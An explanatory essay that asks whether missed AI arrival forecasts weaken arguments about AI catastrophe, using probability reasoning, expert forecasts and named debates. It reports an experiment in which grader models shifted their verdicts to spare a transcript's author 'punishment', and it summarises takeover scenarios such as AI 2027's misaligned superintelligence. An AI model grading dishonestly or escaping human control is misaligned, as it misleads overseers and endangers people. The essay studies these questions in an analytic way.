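# Whether failed AI timeline predictions count against AI risk arguments

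## What is being claimed when a missed date is held against a warning

Some researchers warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Many of them also estimate when such AI will arrive, and some of their dates have passed or moved. Critics treat those errors as a reason to doubt the warnings. Whether they should depends on how the date and the danger are connected, and people in this debate often assume different connections.

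The warnings mostly concern AI more capable than any that existed when the warnings began. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all such work. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The central fear is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and the makers can no longer correct it. Many who hold this fear also expect a rapid "take-off", in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself and a short burst of progress follows.

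None of these thresholds is sharp. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see that the path enters the cloud, but as they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that nobody can say when they entered it. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that existing AI already counts as AGI, but he sets the bar somewhat higher. A forecaster who had predicted AGI for early 2026 would therefore have been right by the article's standard and wrong by Ord's.

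Dates have long been central to disputes about AI risk. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, recalls that a decade ago people often argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in 20 years. Now even people who doubt the risk often expect AGI within five or ten years. Cotra suspects that the remaining disagreement is mostly about how long AI will take to transform the physical world once AGI exists.

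### Timeline claims, danger claims and urgency claims

A timeline claim is a prediction of when a stated level of AI will arrive, given as a date or as probabilities over dates, such as "AI that can do any remote office job will probably exist by 2035." Published timeline claims differ widely. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as the date by which remote work has a 50% chance of being fully automated.

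A danger claim is a statement of how likely a catastrophe is if someone builds AI with a stated level of capability. One example, which includes no date, is "If a company builds superintelligence with today's methods, there is a one in three chance that people permanently lose control of it."

An urgency claim is a statement that action is needed by a certain time, such as "Governments must have binding safety rules in force before 2030." It depends on both of the other claims, since nobody needs to hurry if dangerous AI is two centuries away or if the AI that arrives next year is harmless. But the timeline need not be short. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has disputed near dates for AGI for years and still wants much more work on safety. "Even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot," he writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member,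 goes further in an interview excerpted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, saying that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, many people should already be working on the problem.

In public the claims usually come fused. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, quotes the remark and rejects the scenario, while granting that AI carries many real risks. Two months later the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a figure of "maybe 20%" for severe disruption or death from misaligned AI within a single year, according to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. Each figure combines a timeline claim with a danger claim. Leaving aside any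 delay between the arrival of the AI and the harm, the relation is:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(the AI arrives by that date) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives)

A 10% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe within the decade could come from a 50% chance that the AI arrives by then and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, or from near-certain arrival and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Someone who learns that the AI will come later than expected should lower the estimate for the decade, because arrival by then is less likely. The claim that the AI is dangerous concerns the chance of catastrophe once it arrives, which may or may not change.

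### Forecasts given as probabilities

A probabilistic forecast spreads probability over many possible dates rather than naming one. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) defines the two usual ways to summarize such a forecast. The modal year, or mode, is the year in which the forecaster thinks the AI is most likely to arrive. The median arrival date is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI will have arrived.

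A forecast's peak and its median can lie years apart. Ord's Forethought essay sets out a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and the median is 2030. The range from the 10% point to the 90% point runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Arrival cannot come earlier than the present, but obstacles could delay it for decades, so the curve has a long late tail that pulls the median past the peak.

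If those numbers are right, there is about a 73% chance that 2028 will end without such AI, and a roughly even chance that 2030 will. It would be odd to say Kokotajlo's forecast had failed if 2028 ended that way, because he gave that outcome the higher probability. Amodei made a much riskier forecast in February 2025, when he said that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would "almost certainly" come no later than 2030. If 2030 ends without it, his forecast will have failed badly. A miss is more serious the more probability the forecaster had placed before the date.

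Broader forecasts are harder to test, though. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. That may be an honest statement of how little anyone knows, but hardly any single outcome in the coming decades could show the forecast to be wrong.

A scenario is a detailed story of how events might unfold, and its author has to put the events in some year. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose the year he then thought most likely (his mode), although his median had already moved to 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. Even the most probable scenario can be improbable, just as seven is the most likely total of two dice but comes up only one time in six. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median, which made the forecast appear to have moved further than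 it had.

Part of the problem is how people interpret a named year. Ord writes that academics may hope listeners take it as a median, but most take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

### When an observation counts against a claim

Suppose a friend is due for dinner at seven and hasn't arrived by ten past. If he forgot, he would certainly be absent. But he is often late, and even when he remembers, he is absent at ten past about half the time. His absence is therefore twice as probable if he forgot as if he remembered. This factor of 2 is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

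The ratio shows how far the host should change her mind. If she had thought there was one chance in ten that he would forget, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2 makes them 2 to 9, or about 18%. If he had remembered, there would be perhaps only one chance in fifty that he would still be missing at nine o'clock, so by then the ratio is 50, the odds are 50 to 9, and the probability that he forgot is about 85%. He would be equally likely to be late whether or not he eats meat, so for that question the ratio is 1 and her opinion should not change.

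Philosophers call the general rule the law of likelihood. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, an observation supports one hypothesis over another exactly when the first makes the observation more probable than the second does, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of that support. Neither probability matters on its own, so an event can be very improbable under a theory and still be no evidence against it, if the rival theory made the event equally improbable.

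How much a missed AI date counts against a warning depends on how much more probable the miss would be if advanced AI were safe than if it were dangerous. One school of statisticians, the likelihoodists, accepts the law of likelihood only where the likelihoods are objective, as with coin tosses. In the AI case they are matters of judgment, so two careful people can agree that a date was missed and disagree about how much it matters.

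### Three arguments from a missed date

The complaint that the forecasters were wrong before can stand for at least three arguments, which differ in what they assume and in how much they would prove. The refutation argument treats the miss as contradicting the danger claim:

1. If the danger claim is true, AI of the stated level will arrive by the forecast date.
2. The date has passed and AI of that level has not arrived.
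3. Therefore the danger claim is false.

The shared-premise argument looks for an assumption underneath both claims, for instance that AI will improve itself very quickly once it can do AI research:

1. The timeline claim and the danger claim both rest on a certain assumption.
2. The miss is more probable if that assumption is false than if it is true.
3. Therefore the miss lowers the probability of the assumption.
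4. The danger claim is less probable without the assumption than with it.
5. Therefore, unless the miss also bears on the danger in some other way, it lowers the probability of the danger claim.

The unreliability argument is about the person who made both claims:

1. Listeners believe the danger claim partly because they trust the judgment of the person who makes it.
2. That person's timeline claim was wrong.
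3. People who are wrong about when AI will arrive are more likely than others to be wrong about how dangerous it is.
4. Therefore listeners should give that person's danger claim less weight.

If the refutation argument worked, a single missed date would disprove the danger claim. The shared-premise argument can only change that claim's probability, by an amount that depends on how heavily the two claims rely on their common assumption. The unreliability argument applies only to confidence based on trust in the speaker. It therefore affects little of the confidence of someone who has worked through the case for danger and finds it sound, but nearly all the confidence of someone who took an expert's word for it.

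Each argument requires a different test. The refutation argument comes first because, if it succeeds, the other two are unnecessary, and logic is enough to test it. Testing the shared-premise argument requires identifying the shared assumptions and checking which of them a late arrival makes less likely. Testing the unreliability argument requires evidence about whether people who misjudge dates also misjudge risks.

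A missed date counts more against a claim that AI risk is urgent than against a claim that AI is dangerous, because urgency depends on both the danger and the timeline. A missed date can show that there was more time than someone predicted, which weakens the case for acting by a certain year even if the danger is as great as before.

### David Sacks and the reception of GPT-5

People in positions of power do argue in these ways. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model felt like a "PhD-level expert" in every topic, and many people expected a big step toward AGI. The model scored well on benchmarks, but the launch had a run of technical bugs, and OpenAI suddenly withdrew older models. Users objected to GPT-5's colder manner, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, and Altman conceded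 that the company had botched the launch (Roytburg 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

Two days after the release, David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). ("Doomer" is a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in disaster.) In the full post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks argued that the narratives were "predicated on" a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave all others behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were bunched together on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specializing. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

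The post names no forecast date that had passed. Its main argument is that the early dates and the catastrophe shared a premise, take-off, and that events had counted against it. The headline conclusion, that the narratives "were wrong", is as strong as a refutation, and some of the coverage also leaned toward refutation. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, summarized Sacks as saying that the ultimate doomer prediction, an uncontrollable superintelligence, "hasn't come to pass". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, criticized the timeline itself, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

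The evidence was weak, because bugs and an unpopular change of tone are about as likely in a year of fast progress as in a year of slow progress. The name also mattered. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI should have saved the name GPT-5 for a later, larger improvement, and that giving it to the earlier model o3 might have avoided the bad headlines. The close race between companies is better evidence, because it counts against the idea that one developer had already begun to pull away. It is much weaker evidence against a take-off expected only after AI can do most AI research, since both sides would expect rivals to stay close until then.

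People whose warnings were criticized this way denied that the argument applied to their case. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of 20 people interviewed for the article that Obsolete excerpts, said that the concern "isn't about imminence". Most of the 20 nonetheless said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the previous year.

Those timelines have since shortened again. Wennerberg reports that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected an AI able to match the staff of an AI laboratory at research some time in 2027. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024, and that AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. These developments weaken Krishnan's claim of "effectively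 proven wrong". But Williams, who is sceptical of the fastest forecasts, separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale. The news of 2026 bears mainly on capability and speed, and AI's arrival date does not by itself determine whether it is safe or dangerous.

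## Why a claim about danger does not logically depend on a date

The refutation argument is logically valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its first premise, that the danger can be real only if the AI arrives by the predicted date.

The claim "If someone builds AI of this kind, catastrophe is likely" neither logically implies nor follows from any date for that AI's arrival. Similarly, an engineer can say that a town will flood if the dam above it breaks without saying when, or whether, the dam will break. If a colleague wrongly predicted a break for last spring, the town would still flood if the dam broke later.

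Some warnings include a date, and a missed date proves them false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for about two decades, once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", as Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. That claim had proved false by the start of 2011, but its failure did not affect the truth of the undated claim that nanotechnology would be catastrophic if anyone developed it far enough. Shariatmadari adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

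### Soon or late, dangerous or safe

A claim about when advanced AI will arrive doesn't entail a claim about whether it will be dangerous, or the reverse. Someone can consistently expect it to arrive soon or late, and to be dangerous or safe, and people in the debate hold all four combinations.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) describes AI that is both near and dangerous. In its darker ending, a company builds superintelligence within a few years and loses control of it, and the AI wipes out humanity. Ord expects AI to arrive later but is still alarmed. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that self-improving AI would probably not cause an intelligence explosion. He nonetheless wants a moratorium on superintelligence.

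Altman expects AI soon and expects it to turn out well. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* quotes him writing in June 2025 that "we are about to find out" how far beyond human-level intelligence AI can go. His optimism is conditional, since the first step he lists is solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI to act reliably on what people want. Erdil, who put the automation of remote work at 2045, expects AI later and has little fear of extinction. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by fixing the faults of each version in the next.

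The reviewer for The Argument accepts that a general superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it, but bets that nobody will ever succeed in building one, not just that it will take longer than predicted.

The same logic applies when AI comes sooner than expected. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that between 2021 and 2023, the community estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2033. It would be strange to conclude from that change alone that AI had become deadlier. But anyone who thinks a late arrival refutes the danger should, to be consistent, think an early one helps confirm it.

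### What a missed date does to the estimate

With 2100 as the deadline, the earlier formula for the risk, an arrival factor times a danger factor, becomes:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(arrival by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100 | arrival by 2100)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that the AI arrives by 2100 at 80% and the chance of catastrophe given arrival at 10%. The total risk is 0.80 × 0.10, or 8%. Now suppose she had placed 20 of her 80 percentage points on early years that have since passed without the AI. That leaves 60 points on arrival by 2100 and the original 20 on no arrival by then, so her chance of arrival falls to 60/80, or 75%. The chance of catastrophe given arrival is still 10%, so the total risk falls to 0.75 × 0.10, or 7.5%.

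The effect is larger over a shorter period. If she had given a 40% chance of arrival by 2035, the same miss would lower that chance to 25%, because 20 of the remaining 80 points would fall before 2035. With the danger factor still at 10%, her estimate of the risk by 2035 would drop from 4% to 2.5%. She would have good reason to feel less hurried, but almost no reason to think the century is safe.

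The danger factor also has a deadline. If the AI arrived in 2099, the harm might not come until after 2100 and so would not be counted. A long delay therefore lowers the factor slightly because of the cutoff, even if the AI is exactly as dangerous as before.

Logically independent claims can still be evidence for each other, which is a more serious complication. Rain in one town does not entail rain in the next, but makes it more likely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* treats as important the argument that an AI takeover is more likely if AGI comes soon. Logical independence therefore does not guarantee that the forecaster's 10% should stay at 10%. That depends on whether the claims about the date and the danger share premises.

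Toby Ord gave an estimate of this kind in 2020, in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He put the chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within a century at about 50%, and the chance of losing control of the future if they did at 20%, for a combined risk of 10%. He used different evidence for each number. He based the first on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys of AI experts and the public, who also said about 50%. For the second, he pointed out that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful.

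By 2026, his forecast for transformative AI implied a 90% chance of arrival within 100 years. The two thresholds differ slightly, but if he had kept the 20%, his total would have risen to about 18% without any change in how dangerous he thought the AI would be.

Many public estimates cannot be broken down this way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called "P(doom)", which range from effectively zero to 99.9%, and notes that many of the experts give no timeframe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) places Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at the low end. An expert may give a figure near zero because they think the AI would be safe or because they think it will not arrive. If it did arrive, only an expert with the second reason would have to raise their figure.

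### Easy calls and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They give no date. Some things about the future are easy to predict and others are impossibly hard, they write in a passage quoted in a mostly sympathetic *Book Review* on the website GreaterWrong. They consider it hard to predict when a technology will arrive, but easy to predict that people will eventually build what the laws of physics allow and that superintelligence built anytime soon would be fatal.

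An easy call usually concerns an endpoint that a system will reach by almost any route. Adler, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that will beat you even though you cannot predict its moves. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the book's example of a lottery ticket. Nobody knows which numbers you will choose or which will come up, but nearly every combination loses, so you can safely predict that you will not win.

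Yudkowsky and Soares reason about AI much as one would about a lottery. Training could leave an AI with any of a vast number of goals, and they do not claim to know which, but they think hardly any of those goals would be best served by keeping people alive. This prediction is less certain than one about a lottery, because nobody can count an AI's possible goals the way one can count lottery tickets, or say how strongly training favors some goals over others.

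Their historical example is the physicist Leo Szilard, whom they credit as the first person to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly. In 1939 Szilard wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. They write that he could not have added that the first one would be ready for testing in six years, although that would have been very valuable to know. If he had guessed three years, he would have been wrong about the date, but the bomb would have been just as destructive.

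Szilard's case shows that someone can know what a technology will do without knowing when it will exist. It does not show that Yudkowsky and Soares have that kind of knowledge about AI. Adler, who finds much of their book persuasive, notes that nuclear scientists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control. No one knows the corresponding threshold for AI.

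The distinction between dated and undated predictions is older than the book. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorted AI predictions into types before judging them. Its cases included the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, many of which had dates, and Stephen Omohundro's paper on "AI drives", in which he argued that advanced AI, whenever it came, would tend to protect itself and gather resources.

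Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and scepticism, makes the point more informally in *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026). He writes that other experts have mostly criticized the scenario's timeline. He considers this a small criticism because people tend to overestimate short-term technological progress. He suggests adding 20 years to the scenario and asks, "Does that make you feel much better?"

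Many readers would answer Novella's question with "somewhat". Twenty years is long enough for a good deal of safety research and several changes of government, and Novella also says that the amount of time matters, because people need it to anticipate problems and look for fixes. But his question does count against the idea that a later catastrophe wouldn't matter, since most people now at school would still be alive for it.

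Novella does not think the scenario is likely, and he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what is easy to predict. He thinks nobody knows what an autonomous general AI would do, so building one is a gamble. One can accept that the danger is separate from the date and still find it as hard to predict as the date.

### Evidence about the danger itself

If a missed date cannot refute the danger claim, it does not test the claim, so the claim gains no support when the date passes. Support has to come from other evidence, and Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares have almost none. They argue that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none that anyone can check on earlier systems. They add that the evidence from existing AI is encouraging, because OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1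 and GPT-5 as the company found and patched problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly words reveal little about what an AI would do with real power. They also think safety methods tested on weak AI would have to work the first time on AI strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues object that by this reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone. That is a fair objection to ignoring good behavior altogether. But nobody expects the coworker to become vastly more powerful than the rest of the office, and much of the dispute is about how AI would behave after gaining that much power.

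In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) argues that the danger is not an easy call, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what happens before superhuman AI exists. Before then, for example, AI might help with alignment research, or visible accidents might push governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too strong to stop. If the change is gradual, developers could correct mistakes as they go. Kraus does not conclude that AI is safe, since uncertainty "cuts both ways".

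Many people who worry about AI also lack the book's certainty. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* says most people in AI safety are "uncertain and confused", and its author counts himself among them. Neither a 20% nor a 99% estimate of the danger logically depends on a date, so this independence is no reason to prefer the higher figure.

Evidence about the danger need not involve dates. The reviewer in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things, and later pointed to an Anthropic experiment that bears on that premise. Researchers asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive verdicts about 74% of the time when they read that a negative verdict would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when they read that a positive verdict would.

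The models apparently gave weight to something other than the quality of the work. This is some evidence that AI can acquire preferences its task does not call for, though a preference for sparing someone punishment is far from a motive to kill. This evidence would be equally strong whether superintelligence was two years away or 50.

### If the AI never arrives

A danger claim can be true and still give people little reason to act. Someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but gives it only a 2% chance of arriving this century, should put the total risk at 1.9%. That is less than a quarter of the 8% in the earlier example, where the AI was far less dangerous but far more likely to arrive. Enough missed dates could lower a forecaster's probability of arrival to 2% without making the danger claim any less true. The Argument suggests that most people who are less scared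 than Yudkowsky already think this way. They doubt that anyone can or will build superintelligence, but have no firm belief that it would go well.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that not knowing when AI will come "is not the same as knowing that it's a long way off". Others argue that even a small chance of early arrival is enough to justify concern. *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that any reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 0.1%. If the catastrophe killed all 8.3 billion people, the expected toll would be about 8 million.

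One commenter on that essay objected that superintelligence could arrive in any one of many decades, so the chance for each decade should start out very small. That would be a sensible starting point for someone who knew nothing else about AI, but it is harder to defend when large companies are spending billions of dollars trying to build superintelligence. The Argument compares them to a Microsoft with a nuclear weapons program. Few people would relax about such a program just because the company was probably overselling it.

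How likely a disaster must be to justify a precaution depends on what people have to give up. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the right actions are not very different at a 2% risk and at a 10% risk. That is plausible for safety research, which is cheap compared with what is at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, which would mean giving up much of what AI might offer. A 0.1% risk over five years is a much weaker argument for such a ban than a 7.5% risk over the century.

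## Where the date and the danger rest on the same assumptions

AI's failure to arrive by a predicted date can lower an estimate of its danger if whatever would have brought it early would also have made it dangerous. In the same way, rain in one town is evidence of rain in the next because the same weather reaches both. Two claims are probabilistically independent only if learning whether one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and logically independent claims may not meet that condition.

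The most obvious shared cause is self-accelerating progress, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The date also affects how long people have to prepare, and it is a clue to what kind of AI will arrive. Because of these connections, a missed prediction can be reassuring in one way and worrying in another.

### A worked example

Let S be the premise that progress will speed up sharply once AI can do AI research. Suppose a forecaster is sure that superintelligence will arrive eventually and wonders whether it will come by some early date. She gives S a probability of 0.5. If S is true, she thinks an early arrival has a probability of 0.6, and if S is false, 0.2. She puts the danger, meaning the chance of catastrophe once the AI arrives, at 30% if S is true and 5% if it is false. Her overall estimate of the danger is therefore:

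0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

Then the early date passes without the AI. The miss had a probability of 0.4 if S is true and 0.8 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is one half. Her odds on S fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 2, which is a probability of 1/3. Her new estimate of the danger is:

1/3 × 30% + 2/3 × 5% ≈ 13.3%

Her estimate of the danger has fallen by about a quarter. If the AI had arrived early, the same reasoning would have raised S to 0.75 and the danger to about 23.8%. Before the date, she gave early arrival a 40% chance and a miss a 60% chance. Weighted by those chances, 23.8% and 13.3% average to her original 17.5%, so she could not have expected in advance that the news would reassure her.

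The size of the drop follows a simple rule:

change in danger = change in P(S) × (danger if S − danger if not S)

The miss lowered the probability of S from 1/2 to 1/3. Her estimate of the danger was 25 percentage points higher if S is true than if it is false, so her overall estimate fell by a sixth of that, or about 4.2 points. If she had put the danger at 17.5% whether or not S is true, the miss would still have lowered the probability of S to 1/3, but her estimate of the danger would have stayed at 17.5%. If S had instead made an early arrival certain, the miss would have ruled S out and lowered her estimate to 5%. The shared-premise argument can't lower it further, because 5% is the danger if S is false.

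The example also assumes that the date affects the danger only through S. The danger falls further if a later arrival gives people more time to make AI safe, but falls less or even rises if the delay brings new problems.

### Self-accelerating progress

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of such a take-off, which he called an "intelligence explosion". If it happens, the last stretch from human-level AI to superintelligence might take months instead of decades, which makes early dates more likely. That speed would also make the AI more dangerous, since each new system would appear before people had understood the previous one. The story in *AI 2027* depends on this process, and Epoch AI uses the phrase "AI 2027 worldview" for the belief that automating AI research will bring a surge in capability, along with a range of risks.

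The belief is common inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control" the results. They add that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict.

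Other researchers are divided. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The surveys presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. Yet the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in every profession two years after it first outperformed them at every task, and a 60% chance after 30 years. Many researchers apparently find the feedback loop plausible but doubt that it would produce superintelligence so quickly.

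More recent work has not settled the matter. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, when it might come and how risky it would be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes weaker loops that arguably exist already, in which people use AI to discover better algorithms. It remains uncertain how such loops will behave when they need less human help. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. The forecaster's 30% estimate of danger if S is true is therefore as open to dispute as her 50% estimate for S.

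How much a miss counts against S also depends on why the date was missed. If AI had been doing nearly all AI research for several years and progress was still steady, that would be strong evidence against S. If AI took longer than expected to become good at research, the feedback loop would not have started, so the probabilities of early arrival with and without S should be closer together. If they are 0.45 and 0.35 instead of 0.6 and 0.2, the miss lowers the danger only from 17.5% to about 16.5%.

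### The kind of AI that arrives

If superintelligence arrives in the next few years, it will almost certainly come from today's methods. Developers train large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, but they cannot reliably tell why a network acts as it does. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues asked researchers whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading AI system's choices, and about 61% called this unlikely or very unlikely. Someone who became more worried as the expected date moved closer may have been reacting to the prospect of opaque AI rather than to the date itself.

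A long delay might mean that today's methods are not enough. The AI that eventually arrived would then be more likely to use another method, and warnings about the particular faults of neural networks would apply to it less. Warnings about almost any powerful agent with the wrong goals would apply just as much. Yudkowsky was giving such warnings years before neural networks dominated the field, so the delay would give him less reassurance than it gave others.

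A new method could also be harder to control. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that safety experiments may lose much of their value if researchers chose the wrong type of system to study. Years of work on today's chatbots could be poor preparation for a system built differently. So a missed prediction makes it less certain what kind of AI will be built, but it does not show whether a different kind would be safer.

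### More time to prepare

If superintelligence arrives early, there are fewer years for alignment research, testing and agreements between governments. McAleese estimated that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He guessed that each year of alignment research would cut this by about one percentage point, so alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

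McAleese compared this gain with the other risks people would face while waiting, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. If the AI turned out well, it could protect people from many state risks, so delay would leave them exposed for longer. But using Ord's figures, McAleese put the combined state risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics at only about 0.003% a year. The gain from a year of alignment research would be about 300 times larger.

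The comparison is much closer for other new technologies. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks, and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. McAleese combined these into about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. A safe superintelligence that came first might help people survive the other technologies, but if it came last, people would have to survive them without its help and then face the danger from AI as well.

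This is a reason why a later date could raise total risk, but it does not make the AI itself more dangerous. McAleese gives other reasons why it might:

- Computer hardware could keep getting cheaper while the method for building superintelligence remained unknown. Once someone found the method, many small groups could afford to use it. They would be harder to inspect, might have no safety staff and would be more likely to race one another. McAleese calls this stock of cheap hardware an overhang.
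- A war, or simply worse relations between the great powers, could make safety agreements harder to reach and encourage governments to rush.

McAleese notes that an overhang is less likely if large companies already buy as much hardware as they can use. The companies now spending billions on AI come close to doing this, which weakens this reason for fearing a delay. Political relations could improve or worsen during a delay.

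McAleese calls his rate of one percentage point per year very uncertain, but a rough figure was enough for his comparison with state risks. The exact rate matters much more when judging a missed date. A five-year miss would lower the danger from 50% to 45% at his rate, but only to 49.5% if the true rate were ten times lower. The benefit also depends on when the extra years come. McAleese expects alignment work to become more relevant as superintelligence approaches, because researchers will have a better idea of what they are trying to make safe. Five extra years with systems close to superintelligence would therefore probably help more than five with much weaker ones.

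### What forecasters expect from slow and rapid progress

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large panel, known as LEAP, how risk depends on the pace of AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, and superforecasters chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Members of the public also answer the questions.

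The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth wave of questions, which ran from May 19 to June 10. The panelists considered two scenarios for 2030. After slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. After rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. In each scenario, the panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave these answers:

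| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 for 2030 and by five for the later dates. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists both gave the reason that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event occurred, the experts gave even odds that it would come by 2035. In the rapid scenario, AI could therefore match the best humans before any warning of that size.

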